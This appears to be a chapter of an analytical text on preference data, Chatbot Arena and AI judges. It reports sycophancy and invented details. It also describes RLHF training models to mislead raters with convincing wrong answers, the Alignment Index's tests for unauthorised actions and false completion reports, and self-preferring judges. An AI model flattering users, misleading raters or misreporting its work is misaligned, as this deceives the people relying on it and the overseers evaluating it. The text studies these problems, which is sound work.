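Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate. That fits Chatbot Arena less well than the other two datasets. Its +23.4 covers cases such as a user who insists that a bereaved colleague should be back at work the day after the funeral, where a good response would push back. The researchers report any category with more than 100 pairs, and if this one has only slightly more, its margin of error is about 13 points. Even an appropriate preference could cause problems, because a reward model trained mostly on valid claims may learn to favour agreement in general.

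The same paper tested two other possible sources of sycophancy. One was the rubrics that AI judges use. The researchers trained a small model against rubrics for 20 values they selected as likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness, and against rubrics for each value's opposite. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases after training on the selected values and 36.9% after training on their opposites.

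The other source was personalisation, which involves no further training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so the figures don't show how often this happens to real users.

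*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on successive versions of three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, to find the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. After fine-tuning on example responses, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came in a stage after preference training that used checkable rewards.

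These results count against preference training as the main direct cause in these three models. It could still be an indirect cause, because fine-tuning examples often include text written by earlier assistants that were themselves trained on preferences. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they learned from preference pairs by DPO or a similar method, so they had no reward model to exploit. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 suggests that a model trained heavily to win users' approval could behave differently.

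### Errors that judges miss

Judges can only penalise errors they notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the model was no better at either task tested, but people accepted its wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on questions about long texts and 18 points more often on programming problems. The training had rewarded the model based on people's approval, which more convincing answers are more likely to earn, but nobody had trained it to deceive.

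Missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details, because an omission adds nothing wrong to the text. Participants in Park and colleagues' experiment reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of intact explanations, so some of the 39% were probably guesses.

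In 2026, Arena ran a much larger check of what its voters miss, covering over 2 million factual claims from responses on its site. In ordinary chat, 87% of the claims were true and responses averaged five claims each. If errors were independent, a response with five claims would have about a 50% chance of containing a false one, and a response with ten would have a 75% chance. A long answer full of facts can therefore look more thorough but be more likely to mislead. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's score from votes and its score for factual accuracy.

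### Changing the pairs

One way to reduce length bias is to have annotators judge only pairs of responses whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10%. Length can then explain very little of their choices. Nie and colleagues' filter for length and emojis, described earlier, works on this principle. However, matching on length also removes comparisons between brief and thorough responses, which a reward model needs to learn when extra detail is worth having.

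Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs instead. They took existing pairs in which neither response had a particular fault, had a language model write the fault into the rejected response, and trained the reward model to prefer the chosen response to this new version. Across the five features, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original reward models had favoured lists about as much as people did and flattery rather less, so training against both moved them away from human preferences.

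### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula

A leaderboard can keep all its votes and estimate the effect of style along with the scores. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this method, called style control, to Chatbot Arena. The formula gains one extra term for each feature:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here *z* is the difference between the two responses on one feature, and γ is the weight that the fit gives it. For length, the calculation starts from:

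(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 when the responses have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. LMSYS then rescales the results so that features with different spreads can be compared.

The fit can separate the length weight, γ, from the models' scores because the same model's answers are sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter. If the model wins more often when its answer is longer, γ is positive. LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, and no more than 0.031 for lists, headers or bold text.

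Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of comparisons, and its condolence letters are always longer by one unit on the rescaled measure. A 60% win rate is a difference of ln(60/40) = 0.405 on the formula's scale. Length accounts for 0.249 of that, which leaves 0.156 for the models. A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 27, and the formula now predicts the following:

| A's letter compared with B's | A's predicted win rate |
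|---|---|
| One unit longer | 60% |
| The same length | 54% |
| One unit shorter | 48% |

In this example A never wrote a shorter letter, so γ has to be estimated from other models' votes. That estimate assumes that length has the same effect for every model and every prompt. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records one exception. Style effects were different for models with web search, so the site went back to the plain formula for that leaderboard while it studied those effects.

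The adjustment can change models' ranks substantially. When LMSYS first applied it, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On Compar:IA, adjusting for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Yet Zilinskas and colleagues found that their fit classified 63.5% of votes correctly with formatting alone and only 64.2% with the full set of features. Many models have similar scores, so small score changes can reorder them.

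### Better-informed judges

A developer can help annotators who lack the relevant knowledge by having someone check the facts in advance and giving the annotators a reference answer, or a list of which claims are true and which are false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI judge that determines whether the user's claim is valid before it assesses how far the response agrees. For the condolence letter, the reference could list everything the user revealed about the dead man, so that an annotator would see at once that the fond memory is invented.

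More time should help with errors that take work to find, such as a bug in a long program. It may help less with errors readers aren't looking for. When Park and colleagues excluded participants who answered quickly, the detection rates stayed about the same. That is weak evidence, because participants weren't randomly assigned more time, so slower readers may differ in other ways.

Experts notice errors that other people can't. Arena's audit suggests they would be most useful on legal and government topics, where models were least accurate, and less so in mathematics, where models were largely accurate. But expertise in a subject doesn't make someone a better judge of whether an explanation suits a beginner. A developer might ask a lawyer whether an answer about inheritance is correct and ask people without legal training whether they understood it.

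### Scoring correctness separately from appeal

Those two questions can also produce two separate scores. Arena's factuality ranking, introduced in July 2026, works as follows:

1. Arena samples comparisons and extracts the individual claims from both responses.
2. It keeps claims that are objective and possible to check on the web.
3. AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true.
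4. The response with the higher average probability wins on factuality, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win.
5. A joint Bradley-Terry fit combines these results with people's votes, giving factuality a weight of 25%.

A response that makes no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true overall and beats one whose claims are false overall. If factuality had a weight of 100%, a model could do well by saying almost nothing. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives this as a reason for the 25% weight, and adds that the checks are more pedantic than most people would be. That weight is Arena's choice, and a hospital might reasonably want a higher one.

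Averaging also weights every claim equally, so a wrong dose counts no more than a wrong date. The method can't detect the invented memory in the condolence letter, because Arena's filter would discard the claim before anyone checked it, since no website records what the dead man said at the office picnic.

### Whether style should count

LMSYS presented style control as a way to get closer to a model's "intrinsic ability". On that view, length and formatting are confounders, which affect the votes but are not part of what the leaderboard should measure. Two years later, Arena said the deeper worry was that a stylish response might hide errors, and described rewarding style itself as legitimate because communicating well is part of a chatbot's job. A user looking for one step in a long set of instructions, for example, has good reason to prefer numbered steps.

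Style control cannot distinguish between these views, because the same votes are compatible with both. The model whose lead shrank from 70 points to 27 may write longer letters because it repeats itself, and voters may mistake length for care. Or its letters may be longer because they include an offer to take over some of the colleague's work, which voters value. The votes and word counts could be identical in both cases, so the fit would subtract the same 43 points. This would remove a bias in the first case but penalise the model for being helpful in the second.

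LMSYS acknowledged that length and quality may be correlated, and it planned randomised trials to separate their effects. Such a trial would pad some letters without adding content and, in others, add an offer of help while keeping the length fixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does something similar for reward models, using school mathematics questions whose answers can be shortened or padded without becoming wrong. It tests whether padding leads a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one, and doesn't require complete indifference to length. It also cites evidence that existing corrections for length often go too far and make the resulting models worse.

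Zilinskas and colleagues checked their rankings against external benchmarks and found no sign that the adjusted ones measured capability better. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Developers can then spot a large gap between a model's two ranks and read some of its responses to see what the extra length contains.

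## Public voting: Chatbot Arena and its critics

Many of the votes behind those findings on style come from one website, Chatbot Arena. LMSYS, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in April 2023 so that anyone could compare language models for free. The site was later renamed LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. Developers use it to test their models, advertise them and gather training data, and some now pay for detailed results.

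### From a visitor's prompt to a published score

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any request, such as the one for a condolence letter, and two unnamed models respond side by side. The visitor picks one letter, votes "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one model seems better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. LMSYS chose comparisons over grades because it could not expect thousands of strangers to follow one grading rubric. It supplied no prompts of its own so the requests would resemble real use.

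The site then removes conversations that mention a model's name or its maker, because voters may favour a brand they recognise. It converts the remaining votes into scores by fitting a Bradley-Terry model with the adjustment for style.

Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two, and it began counting these votes in May. According to LMArena's changelog, voters in these comparisons favoured the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the statistical model behind its rankings. These conversations also involve longer and harder requests and more coding, so counting them changed both what the leaderboard measures and its precision.

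### Early checks on the votes

By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 visitors, or fewer than three each, and 77% of the conversations were in English. LMSYS compared some of the votes with expert raters' judgements and reported good agreement. But the models of 2023 made cruder mistakes than today's, so the result can't show whether visitors in 2026 notice the errors that matter. Arena's own fact-checking, described in the last section, suggests that they often don't.

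LMSYS also proposed a test for visitors who vote strangely. It compares each of a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same two models. Suppose 90% of voters prefer model A to model B. One vote for B is weak evidence of anything unusual, but an ordinary visitor would side with a 10% minority five times in a row only about once in 100,000 tries. In September 2025 the site began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous patterns. This should catch people who click at random, but it may also catch careful readers with unusual taste, whose votes can look similar.

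### Arena in late 2026

The Chinese technology site IT之家 publishes *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's leaderboards. The table shows part of the text leaderboard for 16–22 November 2026.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1,520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1,513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
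| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1,511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1,506 ± 6 | 18,286 |
| 22 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 1,488 ± 4 | 44,364 |

A week later, IT之家 reported the same scores for the top two. Their 7-point gap means voters would choose Carbon over Argon about 51% of the time. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so Argon could be the better model. Even Kimi K3, 39 points behind Carbon, should win 44% of its comparisons with Carbon.

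Counts of Arena's votes differ because they cover different things. Arena (2026) gives 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for the text leaderboard alone, as of 22 November. Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026) gives 5,781,909 for the same leaderboard in April. The difference averages about 15,000 votes a day, including some that Arena added retrospectively from converted chats. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, counts more than 10 million side-by-side evaluations by June. The research firm Sacra counts 82 million votes and 700 million conversations on the whole platform by the same month. The 82 million presumably includes votes on images, video and code, and perhaps votes that never reach a leaderboard.

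Some of Arena's newer rankings don't depend on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks, using signals such as whether the user downloads the resulting file, expresses disapproval or has to ask again. In the week of the table above, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a net improvement of 27.4% (±3 points), ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 19.1%.

Behavioural signals need as much care as votes. According to LMArena's changelog, the "steerability" score originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model therefore had more chances to earn credit if it made more mistakes, and earned none if it got everything right. LMArena changed the calculation in September to cover every turn it could judge.

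In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which tests models for unauthorised actions, false attributions and false reports that a task is finished. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), several OpenAI models were near the top of the first version, with Claude Opus 5.5 in sixth place. In mid-November, the highest OpenAI model on Arena's text leaderboard was 23rd. The models whose chat responses people like best evidently aren't always the ones that behave most reliably as agents.

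### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh, Nan and colleagues published the most detailed criticism of the site, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models the site ranks, and they disclosed that they had submitted models to it. They became suspicious when one of their models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than commercial rivals did.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* draws on about 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers, mostly from data Chatbot Arena had published. To find models that companies were testing privately, the researchers also collected 5,800 comparisons directly from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves. LMArena replied to the main charges in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

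A company could privately test many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena under code names and publish only the best one's score. Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta in a single month, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. They called the arrangement an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies.

LMArena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the nine probably include private models that Cohere's researchers submitted to measure the effect of private testing. Cohere had tested no private models before the study.

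The charge of secrecy is therefore overstated, but LMArena does publish results selectively. In its reply, it doesn't dispute the 27 variants and confirms that it publishes results only for models the public can use. A reader who sees one score can't tell whether it was the only attempt or the best of 27.

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Chatbot Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters can be downloaded, had together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that the researchers had put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%.

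The two sides agree on the totals. The researchers counted fully open-source models, whose training code or data is also public, as a separate group with 8.9%. Adding the open-weight group gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. The two sides disagree about whether the distribution is fair. LMArena acknowledged that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. An earlier version of its policy gave the top ten models a sampling weight of 3, and the best model from each of the top ten developers a weight of 1. Companies already at the top therefore received more comparisons, and so more data they could use to stay there.

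In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from difficult Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%.

LMArena rightly objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and that an AI judge decides the winner, with no human votes. Against an unchanged opponent, the same rise in human votes would correspond to about 200 points on the leaderboard, but the experiment doesn't show such a gain. The experiment does show that a model can learn something from Arena data that transfers to new Arena prompts, but not how much of the improvement comes from better answers and how much from a style the AI judge favors.

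Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models no longer appeared in comparisons, although Chatbot Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the models it had removed silently, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. A removed model's score depends on old prompts and opponents, which makes comparisons with newer models less reliable. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

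The researchers also asked the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, suggesting a limit of three. LMArena agreed to neither request, but it promised to label some scores as provisional until enough new votes had arrived after release. Since September 2025 it has used a "preliminary" tag for this.

### The best of ten equal variants

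Private testing can raise a score without producing a better model. Suppose a company submits ten copies of the same model under ten code names. Some copies will score higher than others by chance, and the company can publish the highest score. Singh and colleagues reported a small case in which one model, submitted twice, scored 1,069 and 1,054. LMArena replied that the scores' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. But a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise.

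The size of the benefit depends on the standard error, which is about half the plus-or-minus figure on the leaderboard. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants will on average score 1.54 standard errors above their true level. This average rises to about 2.0 for 27 variants and 2.25 for 50. The next table converts these averages into points, assuming that each variant faces evenly matched opponents with well-established scores.

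| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 10 points | +15 | +20 | +23 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 points | +10 | +13 | +14 |
| 19,300 | 2.5 points | +4 | +5 | +6 |

LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in LMArena's defence, reports that their simulation showed a gain of 100 points from testing 20 variants. The note objects that the researchers chose the width of the bell curve from which the simulation drew scores, and that this width determined the result.

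The arithmetic supports the objection. The highest of 20 scores is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 54 points. Chance alone would produce that much variation only if each variant had around 40 votes. With thousands of votes each, the variants could vary that much only if Arena's voters really preferred some to others.

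Even so, a few points can matter a lot at the top of the leaderboard, because companies advertise their models' ranks. In November 2026, an extra 15 points would have lifted Claude Opus 5.5 from fifth place to second, and an extra 4 would have lifted Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth to sixth. LMArena is right that luck adds little to a score, but that small amount can still change a model's rank.

The advantage fades as new votes arrive, because luck in the first votes doesn't carry over to later ones. If ten equally good variants get 2,000 votes each, the highest-scoring one will gain about 12 points by luck. If the site keeps the old votes, 2,000 new ones will cut that gain to about 6 points, and 18,000 will cut it to about 1. If the site discards the old votes, the gain disappears at once, but the new score is less precise at first.

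Recent leaders' scores have slipped a little since their debuts. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, gives launch scores of 1,509 for Claude Opus 5.5, 1,525 for Gemini 4 Argon, 1,528 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 1,513 for Muse Wonder. By 22 November, these scores had fallen by 2, 5, 1 and 1 points respectively. Selection could explain the falls, because a model that makes the news by taking first place has usually had some luck, even if its developer tested only one version. However, the changes are small enough to be chance, and new rivals can also shift the scale.

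Real variants are seldom identical. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant has 3,000 votes. On average, the winner will score about 32 points above the variants' mean. Roughly 29 of those points reflect a real difference in how much voters like it, and only 3 are luck. More votes would remove only the 3 points due to luck.

LMArena considers those 29 points a success because a good test should help a developer find its best model, while Singh and colleagues see a company fitting its model to one website. The votes are consistent with both views, and which is fairer depends on whether the winning variant is also better for people who never visit the site.

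### The Llama 4 episode

Llama 4 had provided an example before Singh and colleagues published their criticism. In early April 2025, a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental stood near the top of the leaderboard, but the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta offered for download was a different model.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. In November 2026 that version ranked 260th of 427. Old models normally rank low, but this one was close to Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of GPT-4 Turbo, both from 2024.

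Collecting more votes would not have exposed the problem, because voters preferred the experimental version. The score was accurate, but for a model that the public could not download. The remedy was to require the tested and released models to be the same. Under Arena's policy of April 2026, a developer must confirm this in writing, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the confirmation is false. A developer that releases a model early on Arena must make it generally available within two weeks of the score's publication.

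This rule relies partly on trust in the developer, since a company that runs a model on its own computers can change it without telling anyone. The rule also doesn't stop a company from tuning a model to please Arena's voters and then releasing that same model to everyone. The leaderboard score would then apply to the released product, and users would get whatever habits the tuning had encouraged.

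### How few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) also tested how much the top rank depends on a handful of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, they searched Arena data for the votes whose removal would change the order most, and found that removing about 0.003% of all the votes was enough to put a different model first.

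The percentage is startling partly because most votes on the leaderboard involve neither of the top two models. Gemini 4 Carbon had only 4,262 votes in the November table. For a model with *n* votes against evenly matched opponents, removing one win lowers the score by about 347/*n* points, or about 0.08 for Carbon. Removing 86 of its wins would erase its 7-point lead over Argon. Those 86 votes are 2% of Carbon's total but about 0.001% of the 9.2 million votes on the leaderboard.

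The confidence intervals already indicate that a 7-point lead was not secure. This fragility matters more to readers who treat the leaderboard as a strict ranking than to those who treat it as a set of overlapping groups. A similarly small number of votes could not bring Carbon level with a model 200 points below it.

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which visitors voted, whereas Huang and colleagues looked for the worst possible removal of votes, which would almost never occur by chance. Their result matters if someone chooses the votes deliberately, or if a change in the site's filters affects one model more than another. When LMArena overhauled its filters in January 2026, it reported minimal changes in rank but warned that scores based on few votes might move more.

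Oyarhoseini and colleagues (2026) use a perturbation framework to study a leaderboard's stability and its exposure to manipulation together. They estimate how much small changes to the votes would alter the top ranks. An operator could use these estimates to choose which models to compare next, and could also look more closely at the most influential votes.

Because the site is open to everyone, a person who can recognise a model from its writing could manipulate the ranking by voting for that model every time, even with the names hidden. Filters for revealed identities and anomalous voters make this harder. Both analyses show that an attacker would need far fewer votes than the size of the leaderboard suggests, especially soon after a model's launch, but neither shows that anyone has manipulated the published ranking in this way.

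### The leaderboard as part of the flywheel

Developers can use Arena for several steps of the data flywheel. A company can submit a few variants under code names, see which one voters like best, and release it. It can then train the next version on the votes and prompts it has access to. NVIDIA, as described earlier, trained the reward model for Nemotron 3 Super partly on Arena votes. A company that hosts its own model also sees the prompts that visitors send to it, even when the company receives no vote data.

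Arena presents this testing as a benefit. On its help page, it says that companies have always compared many versions behind closed doors, and that Arena lets the public influence "which models move forward". In an introduction to the site, LMArena said it was good when testing and data help models optimise for millions of people's preferences.

This view has some merit. A developer that tests only on its own staff or a few dozen contractors will learn their tastes. Arena has far more visitors, and they bring requests that no guideline writer would think of. New prompts arrive every day, so a model can't do well by memorising the answers.

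A model can still learn the voters' tastes, which change much more slowly than the prompts. Like the annotators in the earlier example, Arena's visitors can't tell that the fond memory in a condolence letter is invented. If a developer picks the variant that invents memories and trains on the votes, new visitors may prefer the next version for the same reason, and its score will keep rising.

A developer that trains on Arena votes therefore needs other evidence that its models are improving, ideally from people who depend on the responses. It can still use the leaderboard to compare its models with competitors' models, as long as the developers are not all optimising for the same voters.

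### Ranked companies as customers

Arena began as a university project and is now a business. In September 2025 it introduced AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives model developers and other companies detailed analyses based on feedback from Arena's users. Constantin reports that by June 2026 the service had annualized revenue of $100 million. Customers pay for what they use, so this income may not recur. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion that October, up from $1.7 billion in January.

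Companies that Arena ranks are thus among its customers, much as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them. This raises the worry that a large customer could buy a better rank. None of the criticism described here contains evidence of that, and Arena would have a lot to lose, because a ranking that people believed was for sale would be worth little to anyone, including those who paid for it. In its funding announcement, Arena described itself as a neutral third party.

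Arena's commercial interests could also influence its rules. Sacra notes that Arena's growth depends on how actively laboratories test and release models. A strict limit on private variants, which Singh and colleagues asked for before the paid service existed, could now cost Arena money if those tests are part of what customers buy. So could publishing poor scores that companies would prefer to keep private. Arena may have good reasons to reject both proposals, since developers might stop submitting experimental models if every failure became public. But readers can't easily tell whether Arena is acting on those reasons or on its commercial interests.

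Arena has released its ranking software and some of its votes, so outsiders can check parts of the calculation. Readers would have to take less on trust if it also published, beside each score, how many variants the developer had tested and how many of the votes came after release. They could then estimate how much of a model's lead was luck without learning anything about the variants the developer had abandoned.

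## AI judges and mixed human and AI labelling

A developer who tests new versions every week can't wait for thousands of people to vote on each one. Many developers instead use a language model as an AI judge to make the comparisons. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference judgement costs $1 or more and an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Developers use the verdicts to evaluate models, to label training data and, in Meta's case, to monitor chatbots.

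### How an AI judge works

An AI judge receives written instructions, the user's prompt and two responses marked A and B. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven such judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They asked each judge to weigh six qualities, including accuracy and helpfulness, and to ignore the order and length of the responses and the assistants' names. Each judge wrote a short explanation that ended in a verdict.

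Some AI judges favour a response because of its position, so a careful developer runs every comparison twice and reverses the order the second time. For example, when a judge compares two condolence letters, the warmer one wins if the judge picks it both times. If the judge picks whichever letter comes first, the developer can record a tie.

The developer then has people label a sample of the same pairs and counts how often the judge agrees with them. To interpret that rate, the developer also needs to know how often two people agree on those pairs. A judge that agrees with people 66% of the time is about as good as another person if people agree with each other 66% of the time, but poor if they agree 90% of the time.

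### Agreement with people

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat responses that experts had compared in pairs. The judges agreed with the experts on 79–85% of pairs, excluding those the experts called ties. In the original MT-Bench research, two people agreed 81% of the time, according to *MindTailor* (2026), a project on emotional support. Agreement is higher on simpler questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators and a judge decided whether a response broke a particular rule. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time.

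Such comparisons can make the judge look better than it is. Researchers often measure the judge's agreement with the median of several people's ratings, which is steadier than any one person's, and then compare that with the agreement between individuals. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) gave people the same advantage by comparing each person's ratings with the median of the others'. The people had rated summaries of code, descriptions of changes to code (commit messages) and the readability of code. The table gives their results as Krippendorff's alpha.

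| What people judged | Judge with people | People with people |
|---|---|---|
| Chat responses (Norman and colleagues) | 79–85% | 81% |
| Broken rules (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Content of Java code summaries (He and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Whether a commit message explains the reason for a change (He and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readability of code (He and colleagues) | 0.28 | 0.40 |

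On readability, the usual method would have put the judge ahead, at 0.28 against 0.23. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges in the table. Each agreed more closely with people than its predecessor did in at most four of nine comparisons. However, the researchers reused prompts that others had chosen for the older judges, which may have put the newer ones at a disadvantage.

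A similar mismatch affects *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which reports that a judge of persuasive arguments agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time. At that rate, one person can agree with the majority at most about 67% of the time, so the judge's lead over a single person is perhaps 5 points rather than 16.

Norman and colleagues warn that percentage agreement overstates how well judges discriminate, because kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two measures. If it did, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement and kappa of 0.51 would imply 69% agreement by chance, when two evenly matched options should give about 50%. The percentages leave out ties and the kappa figures apparently include them, so much of the gap may come from pairs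 that people called equal and the judge did not.

### Why agreement falls where people disagree

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested whether the same texts are hard to label for language models and for people. They took classification tasks, such as deciding whether a passage is about taxes, from 14 political science papers and drew 100 texts from each. Thirteen language models and the three researchers labelled the texts independently, using the same written rules.

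In the seven tasks where people agreed more with one another, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, people's average alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

The researchers then set aside one person's label for each text and called the text clear if the other two people agreed, or ambiguous if they didn't. In the tasks with higher agreement, the models matched the set-aside label on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

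This can happen without the judge getting worse. If 95% of people would choose the warm letter, a judge that always chooses it will match a randomly selected person 95% of the time. If only 60% would choose it, the same judge will match 60% of the time, and no other verdict would do better.

The reverse mistake is to select the items that people disagreed about and conclude that the judge beats people on them. Agreement between people is low on those items because the researcher selected for low agreement. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place, that person also seemed to beat the remaining raters, by more than GPT-4-turbo did.

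Some disagreement comes from vague instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, agreement between people (alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the new rules were more complicated. Disagreement between models can help identify difficult texts. In the tasks with higher agreement, two randomly chosen models would differ on about 8% of the texts that people labelled unanimously and 27% of those that divided them.

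These results probably understate what trained people can do, because the three researchers had no practice round and didn't discuss hard cases. The labels followed a written definition, whereas someone choosing between condolence letters is partly reporting their own taste.

### Position, length and a judge's own writing

Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing AI judges every pair of responses in both orders and calculating how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which therefore favoured one position about 69% of the time. Repeating the same comparison doesn't reveal this bias, since Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time, with a reliability above 0.95. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, swapping the order of the responses hardly changed the verdicts of judges from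 2026.

Length bias also seems to have shrunk. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. But the correlation could be near zero even if a judge favoured padding on some prompts and penalised it on others. Lukassen and colleagues therefore pad the better response as well as the worse one, because a judge that penalises padding makes no extra mistakes when only the worse response is padded.

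The researchers also tested typed decision models, which are judges that return a probability for each option without writing any text. These cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges but are more biased. When the researchers rewrote the better answer to a science or mathematics question in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

A judge may also favour its own writing, but it can pick its own answer for other reasons. The answer may be better, or the judge may have failed to solve a hard question and so be unable to recognise a wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks an equally capable model's wrong answer, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

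*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a different control, comparing each judge's ranking of its own medical answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer changed the effect by only about 8%, so hiding the names does little to reduce the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the bias as a ratio, where 1 means no self-preference. On coding tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judge recognised as its own.

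*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when judges assessed selections instead of prose and didn't know who had made them. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Judges may be responding to a familiar style or to a belief about authorship, which would fit all these findings because a selection has no style to recognise. A developer can avoid much of the problem by never using a judge that wrote one of the responses.

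Adding more AI judges has limited benefit because their mistakes overlap. In *LLMAdBench*, one small judge trained on human choices predicted people's preferences better than a majority vote of eight untrained judges.

### Similar agreement, different rankings

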